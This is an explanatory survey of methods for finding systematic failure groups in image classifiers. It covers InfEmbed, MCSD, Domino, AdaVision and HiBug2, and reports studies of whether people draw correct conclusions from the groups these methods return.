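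For example, suppose a model has one parameter and always predicts the average of its 100 training values, which is 3. Its loss is half the squared error, so $H = 1$. The gradient is 3 − 6 = −3 for a training value of 6, and 3 − 5 = −2 for a test value of 5. Because $H = 1$, the influence is the product of these gradients, 6. Dividing it by the number of training examples gives 0.06, the predicted increase in test loss if the 6 is removed. Removing the 6 and recomputing the average gives 2.97, which raises the test loss from 2 to 2.061, close to the prediction.

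Each test image has a list of influences, one from every training image. By this definition, two errors have the same cause if their lists are similar. For ImageNet the list would have more than a million entries, so Wang and colleagues compress it. They approximate $H^{-1}$ by $M \Lambda^{-1} M^\top$, which keeps only 100 directions in the space of parameters, and define the influence embedding of an image as

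$$\mu(z) = \Lambda^{-1/2} M^\top \nabla_\theta L(z).$$

The approximate influence of $z'$ on $z$ is then the dot product $\mu(z') \cdot \mu(z)$. If two test images have nearly the same embedding, every training image has nearly the same influence on both. InfEmbed therefore runs k-means on the 100-dimensional embeddings of all the test images.

Users of k-means have to choose the number of clusters. With the InfEmbed-Rule variant, they instead set a maximum accuracy and a minimum size, such as "at most 40% accurate, with at least 25 images". The method splits the test images into three clusters, keeps any cluster that satisfies the rule, discards any that is too small, and splits the rest again.

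InfEmbed explains a group by listing its opponents, the training images with the most harmful total influence on the group. The user still has to work out which feature of the opponents caused the harm. Unlike Domino, InfEmbed needs access to the network's parameters and training data.

### What InfEmbed found

Wang and colleagues applied the rule above to a ResNet-18 with 69% accuracy on ImageNet. They found 25 groups containing 954 images, with an overall accuracy of 34.9%. If they used all 50,000 validation images, as the large groups from single classes suggest, the 25 groups contained only about 4% of the network's errors.

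One group consisted mostly of sidewinders, a kind of snake, which the network often mistook for horned vipers. Its strongest opponents were pictures of horned vipers. Another group mixed vine snakes with analogue clocks, a combination few people would have thought of. The opponents shown for this group all contained a clock hand, which looks rather like a thin snake. They came from several classes, as did the network's wrong answers.

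However, to keep the experiment simple, the researchers searched for these opponents among the test images. The network had never trained on those images, so they cannot have caused its errors and at best resemble the training images that did.

In an experiment on real bone-age X-rays, the researchers added a tag, a stripe or a blur to every training image from one of five age groups and left the test images clean. In all three versions, the worst group that InfEmbed returned came from the affected age group, and about 80% of its 50 strongest opponents were training images with the added mark. This result is correct, but computing accuracy for each age group would also have revealed the failing class. Since every training image in that class had the mark, the opponents alone could not show whether the mark or something else about the class caused the errors.

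Like the group of zebras with people, an InfEmbed group can look like a total failure only because it leaves out the successes. An image that a classifier gets right with high confidence has a gradient near zero, so its influence embedding lies far from those of the serious errors. In a test on news articles, nine groups contained 438 of a text classifier's 475 errors and only 14 correct predictions. One group contained 45 business stories that the classifier had labelled "world", and several of them mentioned a country. Wang and colleagues suggest that a country's name may trigger the error, but they did not check how many business stories with country names the classifier got right.

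A shared cause may also be impossible to see. The researchers grouped 107 chest X-rays from a test of COVID-19 detection into three clusters, which they thought a layperson would struggle to tell apart. They looked for differences in the dataset's records of other diseases, but two of the clusters had only six and seven images, too few to support a firm explanation.

### Can influence estimates be trusted?

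The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, with the loss curving upwards in every direction. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that neural networks usually violate these assumptions. *IMU* (2025), which uses influence estimates to make a network forget chosen data, cites earlier experiments in which the estimates often failed to predict the effect of retraining. The estimates' accuracy depended on the network's depth and width, among other things. Later work has defended their use.

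Part of the problem is that one training example has a tiny effect. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) compared the predicted and actual effects of leaving out single examples when training a small network. The correlation was close to zero because the randomness of training hid the differences, and became clear only after averaging over many runs.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested several versions of influence functions on language models. They removed the training sentences that contained a given fact or grammatical pattern, confirmed by retraining that the model no longer learned it, and checked whether influence functions would have picked out those sentences. On average, influential sentences were relevant, but often only indirectly. For facts such as "Paris is the capital of France", 19% of the top ten sentences mentioned both Paris and France, while 66% mentioned only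 one.

No comparable test exists for InfEmbed, but these results cast more doubt on the claim that its opponents cause an error than on its groups. Clustering only requires that similar errors have similar embeddings, which can be true even if the embeddings estimate the effect of retraining inaccurately. The groups have recovered planted blindspots well, including on the reduced version of SpotCheck, where the discovery rate was 0.91 with k-means and 0.92 and 0.89 with two other clustering algorithms.

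### Compactness along a curved surface

Yu and colleagues make the common assumption that images fill only a small part of an embedding space, and that this part forms a curved surface, or manifold. On a manifold shaped like a horseshoe, two points on opposite arms can be close in a straight line but far apart along the curve. Straight-line distance is therefore reliable only when it is short.

Their neighbour graph uses just those short steps. It links each image to its $k$ nearest neighbours in the embedding, normally CLIP's, with $k = 10$. Let $q_{ij}$ be 1 if image $j$ is among the nearest neighbours of image $i$, and 0 otherwise. The manifold compactness of a group $G$ is

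$$MC(G) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{i \in G} \sum_{j \in G} q_{ij}.$$

Manifold compactness is the number of an image's ten nearest neighbours that are also in its group, averaged over all images in the group. A score of 8 means that, on average, two of an image's ten nearest neighbours are outside the group.

A small graph shows how this differs from ordinary spread. Twelve images lie on a horseshoe, six on each arm and none in the bend. Neighbours on an arm are 1 apart, and the arms are 2.5 apart. With $k = 2$, every image's nearest neighbours are on its own arm. The losses are 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 along the upper arm and 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0 along the lower arm.

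| Group of six | Variance | Links inside | Compactness | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole upper arm | 2.92 | 12 | 2.00 | 9 |
| The first three images on each arm | 2.23 | 10 | 1.67 | 12 |

The group that straddles both arms has lower variance, the average squared distance from the group's centre, but the single-arm group has higher compactness. This is because the mixed group leaves out a neighbour of the third image on each arm.

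MCSD, the discovery method that Yu and colleagues built on this measure, looks for a group with both high loss and many internal links. It gives each image a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and solves

$$\max_{w} \; \sum_i w_i \ell_i + \lambda \sum_i \sum_j w_i w_j q_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i w_i \le \alpha n,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on image $i$, $n$ the number of images and $\alpha$ the largest share of them that the group may contain. The images with the highest weights form the group. To find another, the user removes those images and runs the method again.

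In the example, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$, the mixed group scores 12 + 10 = 22 and the upper arm scores 9 + 12 = 21, so the mixed group ranks higher because of its larger loss term. With $\lambda = 2$, the scores are 32 and 33, so the upper arm ranks higher.

Compactness does not require any links between the parts of a group, so two unrelated clusters can score as highly as one. In the example, if each arm held three images instead of six, the mixed group would contain the neighbours of all its images and have the maximum compactness of 2. MCSD could therefore merge two blindspots, a problem that affected every method on SpotCheck.

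### Evidence that compactness tracks meaning

Yu and colleagues checked their measure on CelebA by comparing broad sets of faces with narrower ones. They reasoned that a set should be more coherent the more attributes its members share. To compare sets of different sizes, they randomly sampled 150 faces from each.

| Set of faces | Compactness | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.07 | 42.9 |
| Women | 0.13 | 38.3 |
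| Blond | 0.35 | 36.2 |
| Blond women | 0.38 | 35.2 |

Both measures behave as expected in these rows. But variance rose from 36.2 for all blond people to 39.6 for blond men, while compactness increased every time the researchers added an attribute. Results on chest X-rays were similar.

The values are low because of the sampling. CelebA has 202,599 faces, but the discovery methods run on its validation set, which has only about 20,000. If the samples came from that set, a face in a random sample of 150 would have, on average, about 0.075 of its ten nearest neighbours in that sample. Blond people would then be each other's neighbours about five times as often as expected by chance. This confirms that neighbours in CLIP's space tend to share hair colour and sex, which is a fairly easy test to pass. The variance result for blond men is also not obviously wrong, since most blond people in CelebA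 are women and the few men may well differ more from one another.

Better evidence comes from planted blindspots. Yu and colleagues ranked four methods on the 886 public settings of Domino's benchmark, once by compactness and once by how well their groups matched the true blindspots. The two rankings were the same for rare and noisy-label blindspots, but for correlation blindspots they placed Domino and Spotlight in the opposite order. However, four methods are a small sample, and one of them, MCSD, optimises compactness directly.

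### Benchmarks and case studies

InfEmbed and MCSD both beat Domino at finding planted blindspots in photographs. The table shows each method's precision-at-10 next to Domino's score from the same study.

| Kind of blindspot | InfEmbed | Domino | MCSD | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.611 | 0.525 |
| Correlation | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.474 | 0.362 |
| Noisy label | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.606 | 0.517 |

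The table doesn't show which of the new methods is better, because Domino's scores differ by about 0.1 between the studies and Yu and colleagues did not include InfEmbed in their comparison. InfEmbed's largest lead over Domino was on rare blindspots, where a classifier's own features had done badly in earlier tests. On chest X-rays, its lead ranged from 0.02 for correlations to 0.18 for rare blindspots. On EEGs with noisy labels, it scored 0.81 and Domino scored 0.90.

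Wang and colleagues also report that InfEmbed's groups were more coherent than Domino's wherever InfEmbed was more precise. But they measured coherence by the distances that InfEmbed's clustering minimises, so this result is hardly independent support for the method. The same objection applies to MCSD's high compactness scores, but not to either method's precision.

In its case studies, MCSD found groups with themes that are easy to name. A blond-hair classifier was 76.4% accurate on blond people in CelebA but 33.8% accurate on the group MCSD returned, and a random sample from that group showed only men. Among people without blond hair, the classifier was 98.2% accurate overall but 75.7% accurate on the group MCSD returned, which showed women in old-fashioned photographs. CelebA has no label for vintage style, so the researchers could not check this theme on all such images.

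Because MCSD needs only a loss for each image, it also works on object detectors. For a model that detects pedestrians in street scenes, it returned images taken at night. Average precision, a standard score for detection, was 53.8% on this group and 71.4% overall. The images with the highest loss, by contrast, had no clear theme.

On CheXpert, all the sampled images of ill patients were frontal views, and all those of healthy patients were side views. The view is one of the first things anyone would notice about an X-ray, and probably one of the easiest for an ordinary version of CLIP to represent. A theme this obvious may not have caused the errors. Still, adding such images to the training data raised accuracy on the worst recorded group from 40.3% to 70.1%, compared with 50.0% after adding the same number of random images. On CelebA, the same approach raised it from 37.8% to 59.8%, compared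 with 42.4% for random images.

The weight on compactness, $\lambda$, has to be moderate. For blond faces, $\lambda = 0$ gave a group with 27.8% accuracy on new images and a compactness of 2.94. At $\lambda = 0.8$, accuracy fell to 18.1%, so some coherence made it easier to find the same failure in new images. At $\lambda = 2$, compactness reached 8.09 but accuracy rose to 33.8%, and at $\lambda = 3$ accuracy was 45.1%. On 16,811 images, MCSD took 171 seconds and Domino took 26 seconds.

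### Other definitions of coherence

Konforti and colleagues rank groups of errors by a score with two parts. One measures whether the classifier gives the same wrong answer throughout the group. If $p_l$ is the share of the group's errors in which the classifier predicted class $l$, and there are $L$ classes, this part is

$$1 - \frac{-\sum_l p_l \log p_l}{\log L}.$$

With four classes, the first part of the score is 1 if the classifier mistook every image in the group for the same class, and 0.5 if its wrong answers were split evenly between two classes. The second part is the average similarity between the images and the group's centre, measured on the classifier's predictions of named concepts. The score therefore combines a crude measure of shared cause with one of shared appearance. In a task with two classes, all errors on one class have the same wrong answer, so the first part adds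 no information.

Methods such as *HiBug2* do not need a coherence score because they build each group from named attributes, so its images share a description from the start.

Software testers often assume that failures that look alike have the same cause. *CAFD* (2026), a method for choosing test images that reveal faults, clusters failures by the features of a separate network and treats each cluster as one fault. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) tests that assumption by retraining a network on one cluster of errors at a time. In one case, the score was 72% for the cluster used in retraining and 21% for the others. Retraining gives more direct evidence of a shared cause than any distance in an embedding, but it requires a separate run for each cluster.

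### When appearance and cause disagree

The same difficulty arises outside image classification. Different tasks can expose the same error, and similar failures can have different causes, so *ProbeAgent* (2026), a method for diagnosing failures of AI agents, uses a language model to compare the explanations of two failures. *ProbeLLM* (2026) adds information about the failure to its embeddings, because embeddings of the question alone tend to group failures by topic and mix their causes.

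For InfEmbed, a simplified version of its arithmetic shows what happens. If it uses only the last layer's parameters and leaves out the curvature term, the similarity between two images is

$$(y - p) \cdot (y' - p') \;\times\; x \cdot x'.$$

Here $x$ is an image's list of features, $p$ the predicted probability of each class, and $y$ a list with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The first factor compares the errors and the second compares the features. Suppose there are three classes, vine snake, clock and sundial, and whenever the classifier is wrong, it assigns 0.8 to its answer and 0.1 to each of the other two classes. The first factor for a vine snake that the classifier mistook for a sundial is as follows.

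| Compared with | Similarity of the errors |
|---|---|
| Another vine snake taken for a sundial | 1.46 |
| A vine snake taken for a clock | 0.97 |
| A clock taken for a sundial | 0.46 |
| A sundial taken for a vine snake | −1.43 |

InfEmbed can separate some images that look alike but fail for different reasons. It strongly separates opposite mistakes, such as a snake classified as a sundial and a sundial classified as a snake, and partly separates two snakes given different wrong labels. But if a network misses some pneumothoraces because they have no chest drain and others because the collapse is small, the wrong answer is the same, so only differences in their features can separate the two groups. Gradients from earlier layers may help, though no published experiment has tested this.

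MCSD does worse here. It uses only each image's position and the size of its loss, so nothing in the method separates neighbours with equally large losses. Running it on one class at a time, as Yu and colleagues did on CelebA, separates missed cases from false alarms but cannot separate two causes of error within a class.

InfEmbed has a clearer advantage when one cause affects images that look different. It can group a snake with a clock if the classifier gives them similar features and misclassifies both as the same thing. Snakes and clocks have separate neighbours in CLIP's space, so MCSD would normally return them in separate groups. If MCSD did group them together, it would be because its size limit left room for both, since its objective doesn't detect common causes.

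Whether one mixed group or two compact groups would be more useful depends on the developer's goal. Someone repairing the training data would benefit from learning that snakes and clocks fail together. But no everyday concept unites them, so the mixed group is not a blindspot in the sense of a set that a person can name. Two compact groups would be easier to describe, though even a coherent group can lead people to describe the failure incorrectly.

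## Do people draw correct conclusions from the returned groups?

A discovery method is useful only if people who look at its groups form correct beliefs about where the classifier fails. Most early studies did not test this, and instead counted a group as a success if people could describe it easily. In a controlled study in 2023, Johnson and colleagues also checked whether the descriptions were true.

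### Sixty groups and 180 descriptions

The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 to recognise objects in COCO photographs. They planted no blindspots, and they kept 75% of the photographs for testing to get plenty of natural errors. They then randomly chose five kinds of object (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli) from those the network recognised at least half the time.

For each object, the study used the four top-ranked groups each from Domino, which clusters CLIP embeddings, and PlaneSpot, which clusters the classifier's own features. The baseline was four groups of random photographs in which the network had missed the object. This gave 60 groups in all.

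Fifteen computer science students with some experience of machine learning took part online. Each saw 12 groups, four from each source, without knowing which source a group came from, and three students saw each group. For each group, the students looked at 20 images, with red borders around those the network had misclassified. They described in writing the kind of image they thought the network did badly on, and marked the images that fitted the description.

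The instructions asked for a single concept. In a pilot study without this rule, people often combined two concepts, as in "silhouetted giraffe OR giraffe with striped animal". The researchers ruled this out because earlier work assumes that each group corresponds to one blindspot. A student who noticed two problems in a group therefore had to leave one out.

### How the researchers checked a description

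Nobody had recorded which photographs fitted each description, so the researchers had to find them:

1. They ranked the test photographs of the object by how well they matched the description in CLIP space.
2. They looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that really fitted, following written rules. For "people feeding a giraffe", for example, the photograph had to include a person, and either the person or the giraffe had to be holding food. The researchers did this without knowing which method had produced the group or how the network had done on the images.
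3. They measured the network's accuracy on these images and subtracted it from its accuracy on a reference sample, the 100 photographs closest to a general phrase such as "a photo of a giraffe".

A description counted as correct if the difference was more than 20 percentage points. Some minimum is necessary because accuracy on almost any set of images will differ a little from the average. Chance also matters with such small samples. If the true accuracy is 60%, the standard error is about 8 points with 40 images and 13 points with 15. The 20-point threshold is a convention, and the researchers also tried other values.

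The researchers used a reference sample instead of the whole class because CLIP tends to pick clear, typical views, which are usually easier to classify. The network recognised broccoli in 88% of the reference sample but in only 58% of all broccoli photographs. Skis were an exception, at 62% of the reference sample and 74% of all skis photographs. The researchers left out 44 of the 180 descriptions because they found fewer than 15 matching images for each. The study therefore provides little evidence about blindspots that are rare even in a large test set.

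### How many descriptions were correct

The descriptions that could be checked were correct 73% of the time for Domino's groups, 49% for PlaneSpot's and 35% for the random errors. Only Domino was significantly better than the random errors. PlaneSpot's 14-point lead over them could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38), and the difference between Domino and PlaneSpot narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). The four researchers had designed PlaneSpot, so they had no obvious reason to favour Domino.

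The percentages depend heavily on how the researchers checked the descriptions. One alternative they tried compared the matching images with the whole class instead of the reference sample. Another did the same, but its search ranked images by how much better they fitted the description than the name of the object. This corrects for a problem with ordinary search, in which a query for giraffes with zebras may return very typical giraffes and no zebras.

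| Comparison and search | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference sample, ordinary search | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| Whole class, ordinary search | 20% | 41% | 53% |
| Whole class, adjusted search | 48% | 67% | 89% |

Suppose the network is 65% accurate on the images that match a description of broccoli. That is 23 points below its accuracy on the reference sample, so the description is correct by the first method. But it is 7 points above its average for all broccoli images, so the description is wrong by the second. The adjusted search has its own bias toward harder images. In a small trial with five descriptions, the network was 30% accurate on matching images from the adjusted search and 47% accurate on those from the ordinary search.

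Domino ranked first and the random errors ranked last with all three methods, and Domino's lead over the baseline was always significant. So the evidence that Domino helps people is much stronger than the evidence for any estimate of how often they will draw correct conclusions.

### Why a clear theme can mislead

The students found the groups from both discovery methods easier to describe than the random errors. On average, their descriptions matched 12.9 of the 20 images for Domino, 12.8 for PlaneSpot and 8.8 for the random errors. By this measure PlaneSpot's groups were about as coherent as Domino's, but the students drew correct conclusions from them less often.

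Among the groups from the two discovery methods, the number of images that fitted a description did not predict whether the description was correct. On a scale from −1 to 1, the number's rank correlation was 0.08 with the size of the accuracy gap and 0.06 with whether the description passed the 20-point test. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% overall. About 85 descriptions are too few to rule out a weak relationship, such as a true correlation of 0.25, but the results do show that a clear theme is poor evidence of a blindspot.

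Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the methods look for high error. Such a method can pick out the failures within a kind of image and leave out the successes, as in the example of zebras with people. Suppose the network misses 60 of 300 giraffes standing near trees and 30 of 50 giraffes behind fences. A method could return 20 missed giraffes of either kind, and each group would have a clear theme. But the network is 80% accurate on giraffes near trees, about average for giraffes in this study, and only 40% accurate on those behind fences. To see this difference, a person would also need the correctly classified giraffes, which the groups leave out.

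The researchers did not test this explanation directly, for example by adding the missing successes to the groups and asking people again, but it fits the results. They recommend that future methods return more representative samples. They also suggest showing people images that contradict their description, since most tools retrieve images that resemble the failures people have already seen.

A group can also mislead because it is too broad. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, tested whether a classifier recognised the faces in CelebA as people. Using the dataset's labels, they found that the classifier did worst on subsets involving hats. Domino's top group contained 11,726 images, including 64% of all the faces the classifier had missed. But when the group was compared with each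 of the five weakest subsets, only 13% to 24% of the images in either were in both. The researchers looked at samples from the group and found it hard to say what set it apart.

### When people disagree

All three students wrote equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. One of these was a PlaneSpot group that all three described as broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the groups, all three descriptions were different.

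The standard for agreement was strict about differences in meaning. "Children eating broccoli" and "broccoli and small children" counted as different because some photographs would fit only the second. But it was lenient in requiring only one of two annotators to judge a pair equivalent, and the annotators disagreed on 22 of the 48 pairs counted as equivalent.

People who describe a group differently may all be right, since a group can contain more than one problem. Three people who see the same selection of failures can also all make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove a description right. It therefore helps to collect several descriptions of a group and test each one, as Johnson and colleagues suggest a team might do.

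### How far the results apply

The study is small, and its 136 descriptions are not independent, because each student wrote 12 and three students wrote about each group. The published significance test seems to treat every description as a separate observation, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

All the participants were students, and the photographs showed everyday objects. A radiologist looking at X-rays might recognise themes that a computer scientist would miss, or know from experience which ones are implausible. The study also used only one dataset and one network, so Domino's advantage may partly reflect how well CLIP represents ordinary photographs.

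The students saw only 20 images from each group, and several wanted more. One asked to retrieve other images from the dataset to see how good the description was. Being able to retrieve them would have let the students do part of the researchers' check themselves.

### Checks in practice

In *VibE*, Yuan, Walker and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven developers of computer vision models and found that they seldom tested their explanations for a model's errors before changing the model or its data. One developer noticed other dishes in the background of the burger images on which a food detector did worst, but could not tell whether the fries, the bread, both or neither caused the errors. Another had spent one to two hours picking out images by hand. VibE lets developers search all the images for a concept and compare the model's performance on the matching images with its performance on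 the rest.

A search tool can also mislead people about the ideas it is meant to help them test. In *VISLIX*, Yan, Xuan and colleagues (2025) gave six experts a tool for testing their own ideas about object detectors. One expert suspected that a detector had trouble with cars in snow. The search returned five false alarms and eight missed cars, and the tool reported that the detector found only 27% of the cars in this group. But the text search covers only errors. The tool then adds correct detections that are close to those errors in an embedding, whether or not they show snow. The published figures imply that it added only three. The 27% therefore does not measure how often the detector finds cars in snow.

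Letting a model decide which images fit a description introduces another error. If a share $p$ of the images it selects really fit, and its mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, the measured error rate is

$$e_{\text{measured}} = p \, e_{\text{fit}} + (1 - p) \, e_{\text{other}},$$

where $e_{\text{fit}}$ and $e_{\text{other}}$ are the classifier's error rates on images that do and do not fit. If half of the selected images fit, with error rates of 60% and 4%, the measured rate is 32%. The real effect can be just as large. When Gannamaneni and colleagues used CLIP to find women wearing hats, the classifier's error rate was 38% on the selected images, compared with 69% on the images that the dataset's labels identified. Johnson and colleagues avoided this problem by looking at every image themselves.

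Searching through many descriptions creates the opposite risk, because some will by chance seem to explain the errors. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) measured this risk for language models by shuffling the errors at random, so that any pattern found had to be false. On one benchmark, the search still reported at least one pattern in 22.6% of trials. Requiring the pattern to hold on separate examples reduced this to 8.4%.

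Zhang et al. use a different safeguard for object detectors. A vision-language model scores how well each object fits a description, and they keep the description only if errors become more common as the score rises. This test is sensible in principle, because a real cause of failure should produce more errors when it is more clearly present. But in their main version, they measure the rise over many ranges of scores and use the steepest one. Over a narrow range, one or two extra errors can produce a steep slope by chance. They also offer a stricter version based on rank correlation.

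### AdaVision: describing and testing together

AdaVision, the tool presented in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, has people test their ideas while they are still forming them. Gao, Ilharco and colleagues first released it in 2022, before the study of the 15 students, and published it at a conference in 2023. The user starts with a topic, such as "stop sign", rather than with groups of known errors. The tool retrieves matching images from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images with text from the web. The user then marks some of the model's answers as right or wrong and discards images that do not fit the topic.

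The next search combines the topic with images from earlier rounds, preferably ones on which the model failed. If $q_t$ is the CLIP embedding of the topic, $q_i$ the combined embedding of up to three images, and $\alpha$ the angle between them, the new search vector is

$$q = \frac{\sin((1-\lambda)\alpha)}{\sin \alpha} \, q_i + \frac{\sin(\lambda\alpha)}{\sin \alpha} \, q_t.$$

The tool picks $\lambda$ at random between 0 and 1. At 0 it searches only for similar images, and at 1 only for the topic. Small classifiers, retrained after each round, move likely failures to the top of the results. If the new failures have something in common, the user can narrow the topic, for example to stop signs covered in snow.

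The language model GPT-3 suggests further topics in response to prompts such as "List some unusual varieties of [object]". The tool also gives it the topics that have produced the most failures so far. The user ignores irrelevant suggestions.

### What users found

Gao and colleagues tested AdaVision with 40 people who had taken a graduate course in machine learning or a related field. Sixteen tested an image classifier, sixteen a commercial object detector, and eight a model that writes captions. Each person spent 15 to 20 minutes with the full tool and another 15 to 20 with a simpler version that could only search by topic.

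People found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool as with the simpler version. Twelve of the 40 found at least two topics with many failures using the full tool, compared with one person using the simpler version. Users discovered, for example, that the classifier tended to predict a microwave wherever there was a kitchen countertop. They rated the full tool's difficulty at 3.05 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.10 for the simpler version.

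These results show that the adaptive search helps, but a count of failures does not establish that the topics are correct descriptions. The tool is designed to search for failures, so its users also see an unrepresentative sample of images. Measuring the model's general performance on a topic requires retrieving images using only the topic's words.

### A comparison on fresh images

The researchers compared AdaVision with two versions of Domino, one that filled in phrase templates and one that used a captioning model. They used six ImageNet classes, including bananas, brooms and candles, with five topics per class from each method. For each topic they collected 50 matching images from LAION-5B, leaving out any that AdaVision's users had already seen. Those users had tested only ViT-H/14, a large vision transformer, but the researchers also tried the users' topics on a ResNet-50.

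| Source of the topics | Failure rate, ViT-H/14 | Failure rate, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| "A photo of" the object | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino with templates | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino with captions | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

These figures exclude Domino's incoherent topics, such as "a photo of skiing at sandal". Incoherent topics made up 61.6% of those from templates and 33.3% of those from captions. Other topics made sense but did not identify the problem. For example, ViT-H/14 failed on only 10% of new images that matched "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom".

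AdaVision's topics clearly describe harder images, and because these were also hard for the ResNet-50, the difficulty is unlikely to be specific to one model. ViT-H/14 still classified more than 70% of the matching images correctly. Gao and colleagues describe Domino's failure rates as close to the baselines, but for ViT-H/14, Domino's rate was more than five times the rate for generic photographs.

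The comparison also put Domino at a disadvantage. ViT-H/14 failed on 11.5% of the ImageNet validation images in these six classes, so Domino had only about six errors per class to sort into five groups. AdaVision could search billions of images, drawn from the same collection as the final test. A program also wrote the descriptions of Domino's groups. When people wrote them in the study by Johnson and colleagues, most were correct. The experiment shows that a person with a huge supply of images can beat an automatic method with very few, but it does not isolate the value of testing ideas along the way.

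### Retraining on the failures

Gao and colleagues then fine-tuned ViT-H/14 on 600 images, 20 from each of AdaVision's 30 topics. Accuracy on new images from those topics rose from 72.6% to 91.2%. Fine-tuning instead on 600 generic images of the six objects raised it to 82.5%, so about half of the gain came from training on more web images of those objects. On images taken from Google rather than LAION-5B, fine-tuning on the AdaVision images raised accuracy from 76.7% to 90.6%.

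The researchers also tested 19 related topics to check whether fine-tuning had reduced accuracy elsewhere. One was consommé, because ViT-H/14 had often mistaken lemons next to tea for consommé. Average accuracy on these topics was 91.3% before fine-tuning and 91.9% after, and overall accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 88.4%.

AdaVision would be harder to apply to X-rays or satellite images, partly because LAION-5B may contain too few of them. Even with everyday photographs, CLIP is less reliable when a topic describes several objects and how they relate, so the user has to discard more irrelevant images.

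## HiBug2 and related work: naming the attributes before looking for errors

AdaVision's users name a topic and then look for failures on it. A program can do this for a whole dataset by tagging every image with named attributes, such as the pose of the main object or the type of background, and then measuring the classifier's accuracy on each combination of tags. This reverses the order of methods such as Domino, which group the images before describing the groups.

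In *PRIME*, Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2023) give one reason for naming the attributes first. They measured distances in CLIP space between faces in CelebA. About 34% of the time, two faces that shared at least five attributes were farther apart than two random faces. A cluster in that space will therefore tend to miss some images that fit a description and include others that don't.

Naming the attributes first also avoids the problem of the 20 misclassified zebras with people, because a group defined by tags contains every image with those tags, including the ones the model classified correctly.

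PRIME takes its tags from an existing tagging model. For one animal classifier, accuracy was 86.2% on all apes but 41.9% on those tagged "black", "hang" and "branch". All three tags belong in the description of this failure, because on images that Rezaei and colleagues had kept out of the search, accuracy was 41.2% with all three tags, 55% to 56% with any two and 69% to 73% with any one.

### How HiBug2 chooses its attributes

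HiBug2 (2025) uses a GPT model to list the attributes and tag the images. An attribute is a characteristic such as "object pose", and its tags are the possible values, such as "standing" or "lying down". Drawing on interviews with engineers, HiBug2 divides common errors into those caused by the training data, such as when a kind of image is rare, and those caused by the difficulty of the task, such as when objects are small or partly hidden.

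HiBug2 finds attributes related to the data by prompting GPT to describe the differences between pairs of images from the dataset. It finds attributes related to difficulty by prompting GPT about the task itself, for example about what could make two similar classes hard to tell apart. The attributes cover the main object, the background and the image as a whole, including its sharpness and lighting.

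HiBug, an earlier version of HiBug2, gave the attribute "age" the overlapping tags "young", "teens" and "12", so images of similar people could end up in three different groups. HiBug2 first lists tags for each attribute, adds any that are missing after reviewing a sample of images, and only then tags the whole dataset. According to *HiBug2*, tagging 10,000 images takes about half an hour with 50 queries running at once.

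### Searching the combinations

Ten attributes with three tags each give $3^{10}$ = 59,049 full combinations. But a useful description, such as "white, sitting teddy bears", usually mentions only a few attributes. If the search can also leave attributes unspecified, each has four options, which gives $4^{10}$ = 1,048,576 combinations. Of these combinations, $\binom{10}{k} 3^k$ specify exactly $k$ attributes.

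| Attributes fixed | Combinations | Average images in each, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 333 |
| 2 | 405 | 111 |
| 3 | 3,240 | 37 |
| 4 | 17,010 | 12 |
| 5 | 61,236 | 4 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 0.02 |

Most long descriptions match hardly any images, and HiBug2 uses this to shorten the search. Adding a tag to a description can never increase the number of matching images, so if fewer than ten images show white, sitting teddy bears, HiBug2 can skip every narrower description, such as white, sitting teddy bears indoors. It can't rule out narrower descriptions by accuracy, because accuracy may rise or fall as a description gets narrower.

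The search counts the images with each tag, drops the rare tags, combines the rest into pairs, drops the rare pairs, and so on. It was 115 times faster than checking every combination of three attributes and 510 times faster for four. HiBug2 then removes any group of images on which the classifier does better than on a broader group that contains it. Only this last step depends on the classifier, so a developer who retrains the classifier does not have to tag or count the images again.

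### Results on bears, people and cars

HiBug2 tested three image classifiers on five classes of bear from ImageNet, including teddy bears, with 850 images per class. It searched for combinations of three tags on which a classifier's accuracy was at least 20 points below its overall accuracy. It found 1,086 for a ResNet-18, 499 for CLIP and 384 for BLIP, another model trained on images and text. The ResNet-18 had trouble distinguishing empty-handed white teddy bears from polar bears. BLIP tended to mistake black bears for sloth bears when the picture included something man-made, such as a zoo fence.

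These totals greatly overstate the number of separate weaknesses, because one error can count towards many groups. An image with 20 tags, for example, belongs to 1,140 combinations of three. If the ResNet-18 was about as accurate on these 4,250 images as on the test images in a later experiment (78.0%), it made about 935 errors, fewer than its number of error groups.

The designers also tested models that detect objects or estimate people's poses. The worst tenth of the groups overlapped by 86% on average among four object detectors but by 31% among the three classifiers. They conclude that detectors fail mostly because the task is hard, while classifiers' failures depend more on their training data. However, only the ResNet-18 among the three classifiers had trained on these bear classes, which could explain much of the difference.

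HiBug2 also predicts error groups that a small dataset might not reveal. One method replaces a tag in a known error group with the most similar alternative, as measured by CLIP's text embeddings. The other prompts GPT for tag combinations that are likely to be hard. Performance on the predicted groups dropped as follows:

| Method | Bear classification | Pose estimation | Object detection |
|---|---|---|---|
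| Replacing a tag | 7.6% | 34.5% | 64.6% |
| Asking GPT | 18.4% | 27.2% | 18.0% |

The predictions identified harder images, but the average drop on the bears was smaller than the 20 points HiBug2 requires for an error group.

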